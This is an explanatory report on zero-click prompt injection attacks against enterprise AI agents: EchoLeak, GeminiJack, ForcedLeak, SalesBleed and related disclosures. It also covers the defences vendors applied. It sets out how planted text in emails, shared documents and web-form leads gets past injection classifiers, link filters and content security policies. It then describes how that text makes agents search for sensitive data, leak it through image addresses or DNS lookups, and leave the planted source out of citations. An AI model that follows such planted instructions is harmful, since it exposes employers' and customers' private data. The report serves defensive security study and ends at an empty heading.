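# Zero-click attacks on enterprise AI agents through records that staff only review

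## What zero-click and low-privilege mean when someone only reviews a record

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database query or an email sender, to carry out a task. Companies connect agents to the systems that hold their sales leads, support tickets, mail and documents, so that employees can ask for a summary instead of reading every record. Much of the text in those records comes from people outside the company, who can write instructions into it. When an employee asks the agent to review such a record, the agent may follow the instructions and send out company data. During 2025 and 2026, security researchers disclosed flaws of this kind in products from Microsoft, Google, Salesforce, ServiceNow and OpenAI.

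Researchers and journalists tend to call such attacks "zero-click", because the victim opened no link and approved nothing, and "low-privilege", because the attacker had few or no rights. Both terms are older than AI agents, and they need some explanation when the victim only looks at a record.

### From a contact form to a tool call

Suppose a company has a contact form on its website, and a stranger fills it in. The name, employer and phone number look ordinary. The comments box contains an enquiry, followed by a paragraph instructing software to send other customers' details to an outside address. The website checks that the phone number has the right number of digits and saves everything else as typed. The comment is now stored in the company's sales database, next to leads that staff entered by hand.

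The next morning, a salesperson asks the agent to summarise the new leads. The agent calls its database tool, which returns ten leads with all their fields. The program around the model copies them into the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output. That context contains the vendor's standing instructions, the salesperson's question and the stranger's paragraph. The model may simply write a summary, but it may also write another tool call that requests the customer list. The database returns the list because the salesperson is allowed to see customers, and one more tool call sends it out. The salesperson gets a summary of ten leads, perhaps with an odd line in it.

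In this technique, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads as data, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. It works because a model takes in all text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers put markers between the vendor's instructions, the user's question and the material that tools return, and they train models to give the first two more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and although training makes a model likely to respect them, nothing guarantees that it will. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) concludes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

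Willison named "prompt injection" after SQL injection, in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user tricks a model into embarrassing its maker; in the contact-form case, the user is the victim. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's text to the database separately, so that the database never parses the text as a command. This fix is hard to apply to an agent because the salesperson wants the model to read the comment and respond to its meaning. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of an email attack on Microsoft's office assistant, Reddy and Gujral (2025) add that checking an input's format does little against natural language, which has no fixed format.

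An agent that knew exactly where each sentence came from could still struggle to decide which instructions to follow. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) imagines a document with a line asking the reader to send a completed report to a given address. That line is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user wants the agent to do what the document requires. Sales leads contain many such lines. A genuine prospect might ask for a price list, for example, and a useful agent would draft that email. The prospect's request differs from an attacker's in whether the salesperson would want it carried out, but the salesperson has only asked for a summary.

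An attack isn't certain to work. A model's output varies from one run to the next, and Willison grants that a developer can make the model less likely to obey an attacker, for instance by warning it in its standing instructions. Some products claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. That rate is too low for a contact form because the stranger can fill it in again tomorrow, for free, with different wording.

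### Whose privileges are low

In the contact-form story, "low-privilege" could describe the attacker, the salesperson or the agent, and their rights can vary independently.

The planting privilege is the access that an attacker needs to get text into a record. Public forms and email require none. Reddy and Gujral's attacker has no inside access and cannot query Microsoft's assistant directly, but can send a message to an employee. An internal support ticket requires a basic account, which a contractor may hold and an intruder may steal. Extra access can also make the planted text more trusted. Chang and colleagues describe two attackers who email the same instruction, one from outside an organisation and one from inside. If the system trusts internal senders, its restrictions on untrusted content apply only to the outsider's email. The system could mistakenly give a web form comment the same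 trust if the database doesn't record that it came from an outsider.

The victim needs only permission to view the record, which nearly everyone in a sales department has. They do not have to be an administrator or be able to export data or install anything.

The agent's privilege is what the agent may read and do. Some agents have the same access as the person who asks. The assistant in Reddy and Gujral's study, for example, could read whatever mail and files the victim could. Other agents run under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and may have rights that the person asking lacks. A stranger with no account can then reach the whole customer database through an agent used by a junior employee who has no access to it. People usually use "low-privilege" to describe the stranger's access in these attacks, but the damage depends on the agent's access.

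Computer security has called a program in this position a confused deputy since the 1980s. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which he calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler recorded statistics in a protected directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. The compiler also let customers name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

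Hardy found no faulty line in the code. The debugging code had been correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. Forbidding output to other directories would have broken legitimate uses, and checking for the billing file's name would have missed every other sensitive file. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who ran it, without being able to specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would then have had no token to give the compiler, and the file's name alone would not have granted access.

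Adversa AI's *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents*, an August 2026 survey from a security company, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) both apply Hardy's term to language models, and the latter proposes capabilities as the remedy for agents too. The term fits well, but the agent's case is worse in one respect. Hardy's customer ran the compiler and gave it a file name, which the compiler's code kept separate from the names built into it. The stranger who fills in the contact form never runs the agent. The salesperson runs it, and the stranger's words arrive inside the answer to the salesperson's question. The agent therefore not only mixes up two sets of rights but also has no dependable way to tell whose request it is carrying out.

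### How much the victim has to do

Attacks on agents differ in what triggers them. An arrival-triggered attack starts when the record arrives, because the agent runs automatically, for example to draft a reply to every incoming message. A review-triggered attack starts when a person asks the agent an ordinary question that leads it to the record, as the salesperson did. A one-click attack requires the victim to open a link.

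The one-click attacks on assistants mostly exploit a convenience. Many assistants accept a prompt inside a web address, so that a link can open the assistant with a question already filled in, and in some products already submitted. Microsoft (2026) called this "a practical 1-click attack vector" and listed it separately from instructions that someone embeds in a document or email. Three disclosures from 2026 show the pattern:

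- Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link that made the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a user's personal data piece by piece, even after the user had closed the chat. Microsoft patched it, and the business version was not affected.
- Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) carried the idea over to the business version, where one click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and pass what it found to an outside server. Microsoft fixed this one too, as CVE-2026-42824 (a CVE is a public identifier for a specific software flaw).
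- AgentForger, which the security researchers at Zenity Labs found in OpenAI's ChatGPT, used a link to build an entirely new agent on top of the services the victim had already connected, with approval prompts switched off for the victim's email. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI had closed the hole by June 8, 2026.

In all three, the attacker's words enter as the user's own prompt, and the attacker needs no record to start. A suspicious employee could also have stopped before clicking, though the chance was slim because the links led to genuine Microsoft and ChatGPT addresses, which staff learn to look for. The salesperson who asks for a summary of new leads has no such chance. AgentForger is partly one-click and partly zero-click. The victim clicked once, but the forged agent then ran every five minutes and followed further instructions in emails from the attacker, so every later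 theft required nothing more from the victim.

People disagree about whether a review-triggered attack counts as "zero-click". The dispute goes back at least to June 2025, when EchoLeak was disclosed. In this flaw, which Reddy and Gujral studied, a planted email took effect once the user asked Copilot a question. Fortune (2025) reported it as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent because the user did not have to click anything or interact with the message. Some Hacker News readers objected, in a thread mirrored by a site called frontpage. They argued that the user still has to type a prompt, and that an attack that cannot start until the user starts a chat is by definition not zero-click. One of them was surprised that the official severity rating listed the required user interaction as "none" and suggested "low" instead.

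Others in the thread replied that the term has always concerned contact with the malicious content. On this view, a person who never opens the email has not interacted with the attack, and their question to Copilot need not relate to the email. Starting Copilot is then like logging in to a computer or opening a browser, which many attacks that everyone calls zero-click also require. Adversa AI's definition is consistent with this view, since it requires only that the victim do nothing outside their normal workflow and counts a routine question to an assistant as normal. An industry glossary from NHIMG gives two definitions that conflict on the salesperson's case. The short one would exclude it by ruling out any need for a human to "click, approve, or interact first", while the longer one would include it by requiring only that no human approve the step. NHIMG acknowledges in the glossary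 that usage is still changing from vendor to vendor.

The login comparison is slightly off, because nobody can work without logging in, but plenty of people still read their leads themselves. It becomes more accurate as companies make the agent the usual way to go through a queue of records. The objectors' alternative, counting every action, also has a problem. Varonis advertised Reprompt as different from EchoLeak because it needed no prompt from the user. Reprompt, the "one-click" attack, needs a click, and EchoLeak, the "zero-click" attack, needs a question instead, so it is hard to say which victim did more.

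For most purposes, the broad sense of "zero-click" seems better because it conveys what a defender most needs to know, which is that the victim made no mistake that training could correct. But anyone using the term should also name the trigger. A review-triggered attack runs only if somebody asks the agent a question and its search returns the planted record. If the agent uses that person's permissions, what the attacker gets depends on who asked. An arrival-triggered attack runs when the attacker chooses, possibly with nobody looking at the output. Using one term for both would badly mislead anyone estimating how often an attack will succeed or how soon somebody will notice it.

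### What has to be in place before data can leave

However the attack starts, the thief still has to get the data out. Willison's account of when that is possible has become a common reference point, under his name for it, the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft when it combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text can reach the model;
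- some way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data off.

The invented sales agent meets all three conditions. It can read the customer list, it reads whatever strangers type into the form, and it can send email. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent this theft, but planted text could still make the agent write a false summary or alter a record.

A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public bug reports, which anyone may file, open private code stores, and publish proposed changes. The combination may also be common. Adversa AI reports that 98% of the 100 production agents it scored met all three conditions. The company sells agent security software and did the scoring itself, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A high figure is not surprising,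 though, because an agent in a sales office would be of little use if it could not read private data or could not send information to anyone.

Of the three, the route by which data leaves the system is the easiest to underestimate. Willison notes that vendors have usually responded to reports of prompt injection by blocking that route, without changing the model's tendency to follow planted text. This works only as long as vendors know every route, including less obvious ones such as images as well as tools that send email.

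An answer in a chat window works like a small web page. If it includes an image, the text contains only the image's address, and the browser fetches the image from that address when it displays the answer. The request sends the full address to the server, which normally logs it. If planted instructions lead the agent to include an image whose address ends in a customer's phone number, whoever runs that server receives the number as soon as the answer appears on screen. This works even if the image doesn't exist, in which case the salesperson sees at most a broken-image icon. In EchoLeak, the browser requested the image automatically, whereas an ordinary link would have sent the data only if the user clicked it. Reddy and Gujral distinguish zero-click from one-click attacks on this basis.

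Vendors try to stop data leaving through image requests with a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images for a given page. The policy can fail if a permitted site passes requests on to other addresses. In SearchLeak, Varonis sent the image request to a permitted Microsoft service that fetches outside addresses, and that service delivered the data. Copilot also had a safeguard that turned images in a finished answer into harmless text, but the browser loaded the image while the answer was still streaming in. SearchLeak needed a click to start, but no further click to send the data out, and the same method would have worked just as well for text planted in a record if that text had reached the same page.

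Looking up a domain name can carry data out even earlier. Before a computer contacts a site, it looks up the site's numeric address in the domain name system, the internet's shared directory. The query passes from the company's network to the name server responsible for the domain, which the domain's owner controls. The owner can accept any prefix in front of the domain, so a name can begin with arbitrary text, such as a phone number, and the owner's server receives that text in the query. The data has already left by then, even if a firewall then blocks the web request.

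A full domain name can hold only about 250 characters, which is enough for a password, but longer material such as a contract takes many lookups. Any tool that accepts a web address can trigger a lookup, even a tool that only checks whether a site exists. Firewalls commonly let lookups through because very little on a network works without them. To stop data from leaking this way, a company therefore has to restrict which names the agent's computers may look up, as well as which sites they may contact.

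## EchoLeak and GeminiJack: planted text found by workplace search assistants

The salesperson who asks for a summary of new leads sends the agent straight to the planted record. Employees can ask workplace search assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini Enterprise, about anything in the company's mail, files and calendars, but the assistant reads only the small part that seems relevant to the question. It may never read a particular email from an outsider. In 2025, researchers still got both assistants to read planted text, through flaws they named EchoLeak and GeminiJack.

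### How the assistant picks what to read

A language model can draw on its training data and its context. The training data does not include a company's mail, and the whole mail archive would not fit in the context. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program therefore searches the company's stored data for passages that match the employee's question and copies the best matches into the context with the question. The model then uses those passages to write its answer.

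Copilot searches the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files and Teams chats, and the company's internal SharePoint sites, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Itay Ravia leads the research team, then part of the start-up Aim Security, that found EchoLeak. Microsoft does not publish the details of Copilot's search engine, so he explains the attack by assuming a common design that matches texts by meaning.

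In that design, the system cuts every document into chunks. A separate model, the encoder, turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that chunks on similar subjects get similar lists. When an employee asks a question, the system embeds it too and compares it with the stored chunks, usually by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and lower when the texts are less related. The system passes only the highest-scoring chunks, perhaps ten, to the model.

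An attacker who wants the assistant to read an email therefore has to get it into those ten without knowing what anyone will ask. Ravia says that studying the company and guessing the questions gives a poor retrieval rate. A short email has only one embedding, so only questions close to it will retrieve the email. In the alternative, which he calls "RAG spraying", the attacker covers as many subjects as possible by sending either many emails or one long email that the system will split into many chunks. Aim sent one long email, in which each part was disguised as guidance on a different everyday personnel matter and repeated the same instructions. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various topics. This shows that spraying can work, but not how reliably, because Ravia gives no figure for how often Copilot retrieved the email.

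Aim also tested small spelling changes on one of OpenAI's public encoders. The altered text was still readable to a language model, but its similarity to the original fell to as little as 0.7, lower than the encoder's score for greeting cards and philosophy of science. The researchers could not use this on Copilot because they did not know which encoder it used. The result matters to defenders because the component that selects a text may represent its subject differently from the model that reads it.

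For some questions, the attacker doesn't have to guess. Reddy and Gujral give a request to summarise recent emails as an example of ordinary Copilot use. An assistant would presumably select those emails by date, so any email that arrived the same morning would qualify.

### EchoLeak, from the inbox to an outside server

Reddy and Gujral worked from published accounts and did not rerun the attack. They describe an attacker who is an outsider and can only send content to an employee, and a victim who has Copilot switched on and uses it at least occasionally. The email contains only text, so spam and malware filters are unlikely to stop it. Ravia adds that the email could come from any sender and that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

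Accounts differ on what triggers EchoLeak. Goldman (2025), who broke the story in Fortune with *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, says that Copilot picks up the message while scanning the user's mail in the background, which would make the attack arrival-triggered. In Ravia's technical account, Copilot retrieves the email when the user asks a question, which makes the attack review-triggered. Ravia's version is more convincing, since Aim would have had no reason to make the email match many questions if Copilot read everything anyway.

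The email first had to pass an injection classifier, a model that Microsoft trained to recognise planted instructions and keep them away from the main model. Microsoft says Copilot ignores such instructions in retrieved data once it has detected them, so the protection depends on detection. Aim got past the classifier by wording the email as a request to its human reader. Ravia blames a shortage of training data, because injected text can take any subject, tone or language and few good collections of real examples exist. But more data might not have been enough, because an email asking its reader to gather information looks like ordinary office mail. Chang and colleagues' line about sending off a completed report is ambiguous in the same way. Ravia himself calls detecting such an email "inherently difficult", though not quite impossible.

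Later, the employee asks Copilot about one of the subjects in the email. Copilot retrieves the planted passage along with the company's own documents. Following the planted instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive detail in its context and writes it into the address of an image on the attacker's server. As a second defence, Microsoft had Copilot redact links and images that pointed outside the company before the user saw the answer. The filter caught the usual way of writing such a link but missed an equivalent one.

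The browser would load the image without a click unless the third defence, Copilot's content security policy, stopped it. The policy blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed them from Microsoft services that would fetch an outside address on request. The first such service that Aim found worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. Aim then found another, in Teams, that required nothing from the victim. Varonis used the same kind of gap in SearchLeak in 2026.

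The employee got an answer to the question. Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have revealed the email, but the planted text also caused the model to leave the email out of the citations.

The month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) distinguished probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The injection classifier is probabilistic. Blocking a known way of getting data out, as the link filter and the security policy were supposed to do, is deterministic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, and says it designs its systems assuming that some injections will get through.

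EchoLeak shows a weakness in relying on fixed rules to limit the harm. Once an attacker finds a notation or service that a rule doesn't cover, the rule fails every time, whereas a classifier might still catch some attempts. Microsoft says that when the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, it blocked the technique and looked for variants. Aim's chain needed one link format that the rules didn't cover and one exploitable service on a list of dozens of permitted sites.

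Ravia says the attack could leak whatever was in Copilot's context: the chat so far, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. It could not take everything the employee was able to open. If the employee had asked about parental leave, Copilot would mostly have retrieved leave policies, which are of little use to an attacker, while a question about a pending merger would have brought up much more useful files. The attacker could improve the odds of getting something useful by choosing which subjects the email covered, but what they could steal still depended largely on the victim's questions. Goldman's article describes Copilot as "digging into internal files" on the attacker's behalf, which goes further than Ravia's account.

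### Five months to a fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, after spending about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and that more problems emerged in May. Microsoft finished the repair that month, according to Reddy and Gujral's timeline. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until the fix was complete and published its research on June 11, the same day Microsoft published the entry for CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain to them what kind of flaw it was.

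Nobody has reported a theft through EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and Aim knew of no victims. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment that appears in the flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). These statements mean that nobody had found evidence of an attack, but they don't describe how Microsoft searched for it. Microsoft was at least well placed to search, because data stolen by the final version of the attack would have passed through its Teams service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind because it worked against a product in commercial use.

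Willison (2025), in a short post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, describes the attack as an extended variant of thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products, in which planted text makes a model put private data into a link. Ravia answers that the earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious item, or could take only very limited data. EchoLeak was therefore new mainly because the assistant found the email by itself during an ordinary search and the data left without the user clicking anything.

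Reddy and Gujral say that since the repair, Copilot strips some links and embedded images from external content. They also mention reports of new options to keep Copilot from using external messages in certain contexts. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) compares two controls that customers had by August 2026. One is a mail filter that tries to stop injections before they reach a mailbox, and it is available to companies with the more expensive version of Microsoft's mail protection. The other is a rule that stops Copilot from using any external email, including messages that arrived before the rule was switched on.

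Microsoft 365 for IT Pros expects many readers to prefer the filter because it acts earlier. Against an email like Aim's, the rule looks safer because it does not depend on recognising the attack. But if the assistant ignores external email, a salesperson cannot ask it what a customer wrote.

### Does "LLM scope violation" name anything new?

Aim called the mistake behind EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation". Ravia defines this as an attacker's instructions, from an untrusted input, making a model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted input is the outside email and the trusted data is the internal documents beside it. He argues that "indirect prompt injection" is too broad to be a good basis for defences, and compares the situation with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. Once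 engineers had singled out overflows in one region of memory, the stack, they could protect it with "canaries", values placed there that reveal an overflow if they change.

Ravia also compares the email to a program with few rights that reaches protected files through a set-uid program, which runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. This is very close to Hardy's confused deputy, a compiler in much the same position as the set-uid program.

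The misuse happens at a different point in each case, though. Hardy's compiler did its damage by opening a file, and the operating system checked permissions at that moment, even if it checked the wrong party's. Copilot properly opened the internal documents to answer the employee's question. The misuse came afterwards, when the model combined those documents with the email's instructions in one context, where no permission check runs. Ravia's term draws attention to that step and suggests a rule that text from outside the company should not determine what happens to text from inside. A defender can try to enforce this rule without first judging whether the outside text looks malicious.

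Taken literally, the rule would forbid much normal work. Suppose a customer emails to ask which of two delivery dates is correct, and the employee tells Copilot to draft a reply. Copilot must look up an internal order because an outsider asked about it. Whether this is a violation depends on what the employee consented to, which the employee never specified. Goldman's paraphrase of the term has another problem. It refers to data that the model is not authorised to access, but Copilot was authorised to read everything it leaked.

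Aim also developed a product to block scope violations, which gave it a reason to want a separate name for them. The term is still useful for one kind of confused deputy, in which the deputy already has the data when the attacker's instructions take effect, though it does not identify a new cause.

### GeminiJack and the second search

Noma Security, another AI security company, published its account of GeminiJack on December 8, 2025. The flaw affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for automating office work across a large organisation, and Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud product for building search tools. An attacker could plant the text in an email, a Calendar invitation or a Google Doc shared with someone in the company. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes Noma as saying that the attacker could share the document without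 a notification, so the employee might not know it existed. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate.

In Noma's example, an attacker shares a planted document about budgets. When an employee later asks Gemini to show the company's budgets, Gemini retrieves the planted document along with the genuine ones. It answers the employee but also follows the attacker's instructions, placing the results in the address of an image that the browser then loads. EchoLeak also sent data out through an image address, but it had to get past more defenses. In TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat*, Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, said Google "didn't filter HTML output", so an image pointing to an outside server reached the browser.

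The two attacks differ more in what the model did after reading the planted text. In EchoLeak, the model took data that was already in its context. In GeminiJack, the planted instructions made Gemini run further searches for words that tend to mark sensitive documents. *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) reports that these searches covered every source Gemini had permission to access in Workspace, Google's office suite, which includes Gmail, Calendar and Docs. TechNadu notes that a company may also have connected systems outside Google. The planted text had to match only one employee's question, and the attacker could then choose what to steal, so a harmless query about budgets might expose correspondence about an acquisition.

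That second search was broad because of how companies set up the product. An organisation chooses in advance which sources Gemini Enterprise may search, and all those sources are then open to every query, according to Noma, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. "Confused deputy" describes this better than "LLM scope violation", because Gemini used its own access to fetch data that was not in the context when the attacker's instructions arrived.

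Noma's claims about the amount of data at risk go beyond what it demonstrated. According to Paganini's summary of its report, a single injection could take years of email, a complete calendar and entire document stores. Levi was more careful, telling TechNadu that Noma had extracted lengthy emails but had not established the maximum size. The model would have to retrieve all of the stolen text and rewrite it as part of an image address, which is plausible for an email thread but much less so for a document store. An attacker might get more by waiting for many employees to ask matching questions.

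Neither attack required any privileges to plant the text. An employee's email address was enough for Aim to send an email, and for Noma's attacker to send an invitation or share a file. Sharing a file gives the attacker extra advantages. The file stays in the attacker's own storage, so a filter on incoming mail, such as the one Microsoft now offers, would not inspect its contents. The attacker can also keep editing the file, and so could presumably revise the planted text without contacting the company again. In both attacks, the assistant retrieved the planted text because it resembled the question. Aim prepared one email to match many possible questions, while Noma's example used a single subject that someone in most companies will eventually ask about.

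Noma reported the flaw to Google the day it found it, which its report gives as 05/06/25. TechNadu reads this as May 6, while Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* place it in June. Google confirmed receipt in August, and the two companies had resolved the problem by November, so whichever date is right, the repair took about as long as Microsoft's or somewhat longer.

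Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with the systems that index and retrieve documents. It also separated the two products, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same model-driven workflows or retrieval-augmented generation. That should remove the original danger from Vertex AI Search, since planted text needs a model to act on it. The effect is harder to judge for Gemini Enterprise, where a model still reads the search results. Noma's report says that the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content. But Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know whether Google had cleaned up the retrieved content, changed how the system parses it or rebuilt the retrieval process. If Willison is right that models cannot reliably tell instructions from content by their origin,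 Google has probably blocked this particular attack rather than removed the confusion behind it.

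## ForcedLeak and SalesBleed: a public sales form and Salesforce's agent

Aim had to write its email to match many possible questions, because Copilot might otherwise never have retrieved it. A planted sales lead doesn't need this preparation, because companies collect leads through forms on their websites and salespeople go through new ones whatever the text is about.

Two security companies used this against Agentforce, a platform on which Salesforce's customers build AI agents. Noma, which also found GeminiJack, disclosed ForcedLeak on September 25, 2025, and Zenity disclosed SalesBleed on September 24, 2026. Both attacks began with the same public form, although Salesforce had fixed ForcedLeak a year before Zenity's disclosure.

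### What the form writes and what the agent reads

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which is mainly a database of the people and companies a business sells to or hopes to sell to. A lead is someone who may want to buy, and an account is a company the business deals with. Account details, such as deal size, tend to be more sensitive than a lead's name and phone number.

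Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature, creates a web form that lets people outside a company add records to its leads table. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of people who fill in the form. They need no Salesforce account, so planting a malicious record requires no privileges. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) explains that submissions go directly into CRM records. This is how the feature is meant to work, since a company that wants enquiries from strangers has to store what they write.

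Salesforce also wants its customers to ask agents about new leads. Its product page *Introducing Agentforce Sales in Slack* shows an agent telling a seller about new website leads in Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns. On the same page, Salesforce promises agents that prioritise leads automatically in the background. An agent set up this way would presumably read a planted lead before anyone asked about it, which would make the attack arrival-triggered.

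Agentforce divides an agent into subagents, each with its own instructions and tools for one kind of work. The General CRM subagent handles everyday questions about the database and uses its Query Records tool to fetch the records it needs. In a typical deployment, the tool can reach "accounts, contacts, and more", according to Zenity's report, as quoted by Poireault.

Accounts of SalesBleed differ on whose rights the agent uses for this. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, writes that the agent could access other records within the employee's own rights. 三村 (2026), in the Japanese-language *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, emphasises the legitimate rights the company had given the agent itself. Both could be true if the subagent's tools set one limit and the employee's permissions set another.

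### ForcedLeak and the five-dollar domain

Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, less than three months after reporting GeminiJack to Google. Salesforce acknowledged the ForcedLeak report three days later.

The attacker enters their text in the form's description field, where a genuine prospect would explain what they want. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), the field accepts up to 42,000 characters. That is roughly 7,000 words of English, enough for a believable enquiry and step-by-step instructions for the theft. A shorter limit would probably make the attacker's work only slightly harder, because a request for other people's email addresses fits in one sentence.

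The stranger's request has no effect until an employee asks the agent about incoming leads. According to The Hacker News (2025), the agent then fetches the lead and carries out both the employee's request and the stranger's. The stranger's request makes it query the CRM for information about other leads and send the result out in an image URL, as in EchoLeak.

The attacker has to wait for that question, which could come the same morning or weeks later. That timing can help defenders detect the attack. Nudge Security, a security vendor, suggests checking for queries or emails that an agent generates shortly after an employee views or asks about a particular lead. It also suggests searching the agent's logs for outside images or links that it added to answers while handling leads.

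*ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) lists three weaknesses that Noma blamed. Agentforce did too little to check what entered the model's context, the model was too willing to comply, and Noma could get around the page's content security policy. As a sign of the second weakness, Paganini reports that the agent answered general questions unrelated to sales. An agent that refused such questions might well still have fetched the email addresses, because looking up leads is sales work.

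The third weakness let the data out. One domain on the policy's list of permitted sites had expired, so anybody could register it. Noma's researchers bought it for about $5, and it was still on the list.

The browser applied the policy correctly, but the policy allowed the domain regardless of who owned it, and its ownership had changed. This gap was much easier to find and use than the one in EchoLeak's policy, because anyone who can see a list of permitted domains can check which are for sale.

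Itay Ravia of Aim told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. That fairly describes how the data left, but the step before was closer to GeminiJack, because the planted text made the agent run a new query for data that was not yet in its context. Willison calls ForcedLeak a "classic" case of data theft through images, and Zenity places it in a line of such leaks that goes back to 2023. ForcedLeak added an easier way in, since its attacker needed only the company's website, while an EchoLeak attacker needed an employee's email address and the attacker in Noma's GeminiJack needed someone to share a file with.

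### The list of trusted addresses

Salesforce began investigating immediately, according to Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) copied to a security forum in *ForcedLeak*. Salesforce finished the main repair on September 8, 2025, six weeks after Noma reported the flaw, while Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. Noma published its research on September 25, with a severity rating that had risen from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

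Nudge Security's timeline and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* both describe a two-part fix. Salesforce secured the expired domain again, closing the specific gap Noma had used. It also began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses, called Trusted URLs, on the output of Agentforce and of Einstein, its older family of AI features.

According to PromptArmor, another security company, when an agent's answer appears in the Salesforce web app, Salesforce replaces every address that isn't on the new list of trusted addresses with a fixed placeholder. An untrusted image's address should therefore never reach the browser, whereas a content security policy only stops the browser from loading an image that is already on the page. The list also covers links, which a content security policy for images doesn't, so a planted lead cannot easily make the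 agent show the salesperson a link to a fake login page. PromptArmor calls the list a powerful defence because the usual ways of stealing data through an agent's answer require the answer to contain an untrusted address.

In Microsoft's terms, the list is a deterministic defence, since it does not depend on recognising a malicious lead. It still needs upkeep after one expired domain is bought back, because any listed domain could expire or start passing requests on to other sites.

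A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs". The patches addressed only one of the three weaknesses that Noma named, the one that let data leave. The agent still read the stranger's description in the same context as the employee's question, and the model could still follow instructions in it. 三村 likewise describes the list of trusted URLs as one layer of defence among several rather than a feature that prevents prompt injection.

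On August 25, 2025, while still working on ForcedLeak, Salesforce also announced a change to the confirmation setting of several agent actions, including adding a comment to a support case, creating a case and cancelling an order. The notice in its *Security Advisories* gives protection against prompt injection as the reason, so the change presumably made the agent ask a person before it acted. Such a rule can stop planted text from making the agent cancel an order, but it would not have stopped ForcedLeak, in which the agent only looked up records and wrote an answer. The rule also protects only the actions for which someone has switched it on, a limitation that came up again in SalesBleed.

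The Hacker News passes on advice that customers search existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions. This is worth doing even after a repair, because a planted lead stays in the database and may work again if an attacker finds another way to get data out. Noma also recommends strict validation of every field that outsiders can fill in, and Nudge Security recommends stripping web code and references to outside files from leads. Stripping code removes a ready-made image but not a request written in plain English.

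### PipeLeak: the same form, with email as the way out

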